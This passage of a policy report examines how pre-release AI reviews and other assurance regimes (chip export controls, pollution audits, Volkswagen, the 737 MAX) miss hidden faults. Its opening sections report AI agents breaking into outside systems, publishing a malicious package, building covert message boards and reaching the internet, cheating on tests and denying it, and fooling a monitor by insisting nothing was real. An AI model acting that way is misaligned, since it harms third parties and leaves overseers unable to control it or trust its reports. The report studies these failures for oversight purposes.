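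This matters for a review because a determined attacker can spend more on one task than a tester spends on each of a thousand. The agents that drove the break-in at Hugging Face used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning and became more willing to take risks as they went on. A tester who stopped each run after an hour to save money would not have seen how the agents behaved later.

A regulator could ask for results at several spending levels and check whether the score is still rising at the highest one. If it is, that score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability, which may be much higher.

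### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues' warning about models that recognise a test applies to conduct as well as to hidden abilities, because a model that behaves better under test will look safer than it is. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly described their surroundings as simulated, so they might be more careful in the real world. But Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation while attacking real systems. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad conduct in a test because the model recognised the test.

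A model's written reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 attacked outside systems, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the company removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model had repeatedly written that nothing was real, and the monitor had treated this as true.

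Models are no more reliable when testers question them afterwards. In another study, the British institute found that all five models cheated on cyber tasks and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Reviewers need evidence of what a model did besides its own account.

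### Changes after the review

Further training can change a model's test results, as Anthropic found using a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

A reviewer who saw only the ordinary Opus 4.8 would have had good reason to clear it on this point. The difference matters most for models with published weights, because outsiders can train them further.

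### Harm during internal use

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened before any release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

OpenAI had cut off many of its agents from the internet and from each other. On 12 May, during training, one agent left a note on an internal server that supplies software packages, asking whether others had found a missing file. Over the following weeks agents turned the server into a message board, and on 26 May one used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a server failure in July did not know how significant the agents' activity was. They rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, and restarted the cyber tests, but the agents built another board within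 days.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers, and some kept hacking because they had read online that finding the answer would not be enough to pass. OpenAI's version of the test had no such rule, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

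Anthropic's four incidents began with a simpler mistake by an outside partner, which misconfigured cyber exercises it had built that should have been isolated from the internet. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, and deleted records. Anthropic acknowledges that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

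On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also broken into a real website during tests by Irregular, a security firm, because a fictional target had the same name as a real one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported this alongside the British institute's announcement the same day. In September, Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026) described another case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in mid-June to share answers. OpenAI acknowledged this after outside researchers made it public.

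The time it took to notice an incident varied a great deal:

| Incident | Began | Discovered | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agents reach the internet and later Hugging Face | 26 May 2026 | 19 July, apart from early signs in May | An alert about unusual use of credentials |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August | Staff gathering transcripts for METR |
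| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act outside the British test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | An alert about data leaving through Tor |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's own alert. In January, Anthropic had direct evidence of dangerous conduct by an unreleased model in the records of a test meant to inform its release, but nobody found that evidence for seven months.

A government could require clearance before internal use, but testing a model means running it, and in these cases the testing caused the harm. Inspectors would therefore have to check the containment first. Without judging the model, they could confirm that a test network has no route to the internet, that software watches the agents in real time, and that somebody has the authority to stop a run. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as planned.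 OpenAI's agents would be harder to contain this way, because they found new ways through a barrier that was in place.

### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published test results for models on the market. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring of a task by cheating. It reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

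| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google, Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and 0.8% would be a single run. Plausible values for Opus 5.5 range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

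The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an earlier Astra model that a test would measure its own ability at chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "own ability" that ruled out outside help, the model used one in none of 5 games. Some apparent cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, though this explanation is less convincing when an agent deletes a colleague's file.

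Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The figures show that developers could release a model that cheats in more than half of these runs, but not that a reviewer missed the cheating. A review might have found it and let the model through, since no American or British rule makes cheating a ground for refusal, and the two institutes mostly look for more extreme dangers. A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because its behavior in ordinary office scenarios may be a poor predictor of its behavior in a difficult hacking task that runs for 30 hours.

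An outside company with private tests can tell models apart by their conduct as well as their ability, which is useful to a regulator. A licensing law could set a maximum rate of cheating, though developers would then have a strong reason to train their models for such tests.

### A biology threshold and the problem of sudden jumps

Reviewers of biological risk often have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic uses two thresholds, and the lower one covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it. The higher threshold covers help with novel weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

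It is reasonable to doubt that a review before release can detect an unsafe model. If abilities rise steadily, successive tests show that models are approaching a dangerous level, and a developer can strengthen safeguards before a model reaches it. A sudden jump gives no such warning, so safety depends on testing the new model correctly the first time. That is especially hard for novel weapons. Testers can compare a model's advice on a known virus with what experts already know, but they have nothing to compare it with for a weapon nobody has made, and making one to check the advice would be indefensible.

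### How someone could measure the miss rate

None of the tests described here measures what share of unsafe models reviewers would clear. The British report counts unsanctioned actions and Gray Swan counts cheating, but neither figure shows how many dangers the testers overlooked.

The amount of cheating a review finds can depend heavily on its method. An earlier audit by NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a cyber benchmark. Kouremetis checked 1,518 runs of hacking tasks individually and found it in 37.1% of passes. The two figures have different denominators and probably cover different models, so they don't prove that the NIST audit missed nearly everything. But a regulator who had seen only NIST's figure would have thought the problem negligible.

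To measure how often a review misses unsafe models, researchers need to know the right answers beforehand. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this on a small scale by planting opportunities to cheat in programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. A study of a whole review would plant faults in models instead. Anthropic's cheating version of Opus 4.8 would be a good candidate. Reviewers would receive it among ordinary models, without knowing which was which, and would have the same access and deadline as in a real review. Researchers could measure false alarms by counting how often reviewers flagged the ordinary models.

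The study would also need to be large. If reviewers missed 4 of 20 faulty models, the measured miss rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. With 20 misses out of 100, the range would narrow to between 13% and 29%. Training 100 faulty frontier models would be very expensive, so researchers would probably have to modify existing models and accept that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

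A cheaper method would be for CAISI and the British institute to review the same model separately and use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many faults both missed, as suppliers could do with two detectors of fraudulent accounts. CAISI could also start with its records of more than 40 evaluations. For each model that was later released, it could publish what its testers concluded, how long they had, and which serious faults came to light in the year after release.

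## False assurances and evasion: what the evidence shows

Nobody has measured how many dangerous AI models pass a review. Chips are easier to count, so researchers have estimated how many got past American export controls, and prosecutors have described how some of them did. Other industries offer better evidence, including a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India, on what makes false assurances rarer.

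### How many chips reached China

In the best-known early estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS extrapolated from known cases, multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle in a year. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of China's new capacity for training models that year, but the plausible range was 1% to 40%.

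Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 chip. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and arrived at a lower number.

| Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years, with 90% range |
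|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, extended by ChinaTalk | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the totals, because each comes from its own simulation.

Epoch worked from two directions. It listed the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and it separately estimated sales on the grey market inside China. A simplified version of the first calculation is

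total smuggled = alleged chips × share that really arrived ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If half of the alleged chips arrived and a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the total is 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 564,000. That is close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch's full simulation for this side. The total would be about 1.4 million if 10% of smuggling comes to light and about 176,000 if 80% does, so most of the uncertainty comes from a detection rate that nobody has measured. Epoch based its central value of about 25% partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

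Two cases, those of the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about 90% of the list of allegations. Megaspeed may have diverted nothing, and Epoch's model allows for that possibility. The grey-market calculation gives a similar median of 700,000, but it uses a method from CNAS. ChinaTalk's estimate also starts from the CNAS figure, so the three estimates agree partly because they are not independent.

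Records of individual purchases show far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public documents, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These counts are minimums because they include only chips named in documents.

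None of the estimates covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### What prosecutors allege

By mid-November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) had counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four of the cases using the government's papers.

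| Case | Alleged false statement | Alleged quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, New York | A company in Southeast Asia was the final user | $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million of them sent to China in a few weeks |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Malaysia was the destination | $300 million of servers |
| Hao Global, Houston | The goods were "adapter modules" or ordinary servers | $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including attempted exports |
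| Janford Realtor, Tampa | A property company was the buyer | 400 A100 chips exported; agents stopped another 50 H200s |

The dollar figures measure different things, so adding them together doesn't give a total for smuggling. In the Houston case, Epoch says, based on a plea agreement, that 1,776 H100s likely reached China, far fewer than one would expect from the $160 million headline figure.

In these cases, prosecutors accuse people of bypassing the licensing office rather than lying to it. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that in a Los Angeles case, the paperwork looked valid when the goods left because shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time. Officials could have judged applications much better and still caught none of this. In the earlier formula, the problem is c, the share of cases that go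 through review. The November rule, which requires licences for both countries, should raise c.

The Super Micro case involved a private check instead. The indictment charges co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in Taiwan and a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they gave the manufacturer false records naming the Southeast Asian company as the user of servers that went on to China. When the manufacturer's compliance team inspected the servers in August 2025, they allegedly showed it thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the team recorded 2,107 servers.

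Commerce Department officials inspected later. Cameras recorded the broker, Willy Sun, and others moving serial-number labels onto replicas the day before, so they evidently knew when to expect the visit. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court next May, and the manager remains at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

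Both visits appear to have relied on counting boxes and reading labels. Asking someone to switch on 20 randomly chosen servers and run a short program would have exposed the replicas in minutes. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that journalists had already reported in December 2024, eight months before the August audit, that smugglers were copying serial numbers ahead of inspections.

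The threat of prison seems to have had little effect on some of the people involved. According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2026), a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about other smuggling arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing-face emojis and kept working with the other two defendants. Fines deter a shell company even less. The US attorney in Houston said Hao Global had "virtually no assets", so it is an extreme case of the party in Shavell's model that cannot pay for the harm it does.

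### The Megaspeed affair

C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, imported about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and cites press reports that it was the largest importer of that hardware in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 chips in those imports, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and this gap of about 50,000 is the main reason for suspicion.

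A gap in an inventory is not proof of smuggling, since chips may sit in a warehouse or at a site that the count did not cover. Nvidia said in the past that it had found no evidence of diversion, as Tom's Hardware noted. The public record in early December 2026 supports some statements much better than others:

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| Commerce began investigating in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 | Official statement |
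| Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 | Official statement and Nvidia |
| Commerce has blacklisted seven companies, three of them with Megaspeed in the name | Official action, which is not a court's finding |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Suspicion under criminal investigation; Megaspeed denies the allegations |
| Commerce stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer contacted the agents | Press report citing unnamed sources |

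*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The agents declined to meet. Kessler reportedly told them to keep handling the case by the book, and the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause. The two departments' joint statement says only that Justice took the lead after the June inspection. The order of events does not show that the email caused the pause.

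EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. Since February 2025, Singapore has been separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

Nvidia's assurance about Megaspeed has weakened. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". Two days later his written statement to the Senate said that he "did not believe" it was doing so. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) points out that the later wording would hold even if Megaspeed were found to have diverted chips. *Jensen Huang hearing*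 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang also told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips into China. That statement leaves open who the smugglers were.

The timing of the government's response matters whatever investigators find about Megaspeed. Commerce suspected the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia says that it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed and that it blocked sales voluntarily (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). BIS did use such a letter against Anthropic in June 2026, a day after hearing of a jailbreak. Investigators sometimes hold back to avoid alerting a suspect, but sales could continue in the meantime.

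### Who finds the false statements

As far as the public record shows, none of the main cases began with a licensing officer noticing something wrong in an application. Commerce says it found Megaspeed through "proactive monitoring" of possible diversion. It is unclear how investigators first suspected the Super Micro buyer, though Epoch notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to it long before anyone brought charges.

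Outsiders have supplied much of the evidence. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 after an anonymous tip about servers that had gone to Malaysia. A Singaporean minister could not say whether Malaysia was their final destination (Fortune, 2025). Allen told Congress that in 2024 journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks. Reporters also supplied many of the smaller cases on Epoch's list.

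BIS has too few people to do this work itself. In 2023 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, with one covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It received about 38,000 licence applications that year and carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks, visits to see whether goods are where they should be and held by the right people. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product, from chemicals to aircraft parts.

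Weak follow-up after approval is an old problem. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office examined three years of export licences for sensitive goods going to countries of concern. The Commerce Department had made post-shipment checks on 428 of the 7,680 licences, or less than 6%. The auditors also found that officials often did not check whether the buyer was keeping to the licence conditions, and that some host governments limited inspectors' access. More inspectors would help raise the number of checks, but they would still need better instructions and the host government's consent.

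### Whether leaky controls still work

A control that fails to stop smuggling can still be useful if it makes chips scarcer or more expensive, or delays their arrival. Prices suggest that this one does. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and that in one case the price of a broker's roughly 2,000 chips rose from about $50 million to $103 million. A developer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same budget. If smuggling were easy, competition among smugglers would have eliminated the premium.

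The quantities support the same conclusion. Epoch's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world total, a small share for the second-largest economy and home to several of the leading developers outside the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

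The controls are only part of the reason for the small share, because China's government has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that American rules allowed for much of this period. Epoch estimates that smuggling roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025. Smuggling also rose when the United States tightened its rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled in the few months of 2025 when H20 sales needed a licence. The top of Epoch's range would mean that most of China's computing power at the end of 2025 was smuggled.

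The safety risk depends on how much computing power a dangerous project needs, and 3% of the world's supply is more than enough. Epoch estimates that the servers in the Super Micro case had the computing power of about 141,000 H100 chips. If half of them reached China and ended up in one cluster, it could perform more than 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, twice California's threshold for a frontier model. This assumes the chips run at 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier estimates. Smugglers who sell to many buyers would scatter the chips, which would make such a cluster less likely. Even so, the controls seem better suited to slowing a whole country's AI industry than to preventing any particular model.

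### Gujarat: changing who pays the auditor

Criminal cases show how people cheat but not what would have made them honest, which an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat can show. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as an exporter chooses the laboratory that tests its chips under the January 2026 rule.

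Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. For about half of the factories, chosen by lot, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians revisited a random sample of the sites to repeat the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

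Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and kept misreporting for the factories that paid them directly, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill. Factories under the new rules cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mainly from the heaviest polluters.

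This is much stronger evidence than anything available for AI, because the lottery made the two groups alike at the start. Its main limit is that the changes were introduced together, so the trial can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or repeat measurements. A government that copied only one of them could not count on the same result.

The researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, that gives reason to doubt that inspections alone are enough. The regulator more than doubled its visits to a random set of factories. Inspectors cited more violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator also imposed costly penalties no more often than before, because it reserved them for extreme polluters and the extra visits did not find more of those. Factories had learned that a citation usually led to nothing.

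### Defence contractors who mark their own work

American defence contractors that handle sensitive information must meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. Since late 2020, they have had to assess themselves and send the Defense Department a score, which runs from −203 to a perfect 110. The department can inspect contractors, but for most of them nobody outside the company checked the score.

When the department introduced the scores, it reported that only 36% of the contractors it had inspected on site met all 110 security requirements already in their contracts. The other 64% had not necessarily lied, because the rules let a contractor list the gaps it planned to close. But the result shows that a signed contract was poor evidence of a contractor's security.

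MorseCorp, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the true score as −142. The company left the old figure in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Georgia Tech paid $875,000 the same year to settle claims, including that it had submitted a score of 98 for a computer environment that prosecutors called fictitious. The university did not admit liability.

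In both cases insiders had reported the problem. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud on the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. An employee can see things that an inspector with a day's notice will miss, and the reward offsets some of the risk to their career. These cases can't be used to estimate how common inflated scores are, because they come from complaints and not from a random sample.

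The department is now phasing in outside certification for many contracts. Each contractor still chooses and pays its certifier, as in Gujarat before the trial, so it is unclear how honestly the certifiers will report.

### Volkswagen and the test it could recognise

American regulators approve each year's car models before they go on sale, and they used to rely heavily on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this test, partly by detecting that the wheels were turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software switched the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road.

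The cars passed regulators' laboratory tests from the 2009 model year until 2015. Volkswagen eventually acknowledged that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software. The laboratories measured accurately throughout, and the cars would have passed further tests of the same kind.

Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the difference while working under a small research contract. They put portable equipment in three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within it. The engineers published the results in May 2014.

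Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and offering a software fix. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesel models for 2016 without an explanation. Pre-clearance had failed to catch the cheating, but the company's need for the next approval forced it to confess. It later received a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

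### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw Boeing's unit of roughly 1,500. Advocates of AI licensing cite this system of aircraft certification as a model.

The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, had new software that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change, and the pilots' manual did not mention the software. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

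Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. A House committee also found weaker forms of pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with FAA authority said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Delegation explains only part of the failure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the legal power to ground the planes, but it warned pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

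### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reforms would suit chip laboratories almost without change, because anyone who measures a chip properly gets about the same result, as with emissions from a factory chimney. BIS could keep a list of approved laboratories, assign one to each exporter at random, collect the fee itself and retest a few chips from random batches.

The Gujarat approach is less suited to auditors of AI developers. Each company that signed the White House commitment picks its own auditor, so the conflict of interest is the same. But Gujarat had many auditors and one agreed way to measure smoke, whereas few firms can examine a frontier model, and they may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. If a regulator rotates four firms among six developers, each firm will soon hope for other work from the companies it audits. Central payment would still help, because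 it removes the most direct reason to please the client, but the regulator could seldom prove that a favourable report was false.

A regulator could cheaply run an equivalent of the road test that exposed Volkswagen on hosted models. It would open ordinary accounts, send the public version the same kinds of request it had sent the reviewed one, and check whether the safeguards still hold. That would catch a developer that submitted a more cautious model than it sold, or one that loosened its filters after approval. It would do little to detect rare faults or to check models that a company uses only internally. Covert testing is also harder with AI than it was with cars, because a model may recognise a test even if no engineer programmed it to. Randomly chosen records of real use would be better evidence in that respect, but collecting them raises the privacy problems of customer monitoring.

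Inspecting chips without notice is feasible in Texas but much less so in Malaysia, where American officials need permission. If a host government insists on notice, inspectors can still keep their choice of servers secret until they arrive. They have no similar way to check who is using the chips, because a data centre that knows when they are coming can stop serving a forbidden customer for an afternoon.

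Withholding the next approval would be a strong penalty for AI developers and cloud companies, but it would not deter shell companies set up for one shipment. Rewards for informants may work better against them, since smuggling needs brokers, warehouse staff and shippers, any of whom could report it.

The problems with Boeing's certification could recur under AI licensing, because developers already do most of the safety testing of their own models, and a regulator as small as CAISI would have to delegate even more than the FAA did. The law could require developers to report any change that undermines an earlier test, and protect employees who report such changes themselves, but someone at the agency would still have to understand the report and be willing to halt a popular product.

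The chance to learn from mistakes is the hardest part of these cases to carry over to AI. Auditors in Gujarat learned over two years that false readings would cost them money, and the factories then had time to clean up. Volkswagen could recall its cars. Repeated checks can improve the conduct of a developer that releases a dozen hosted models, but they come too late the first time a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help make a new pathogen.
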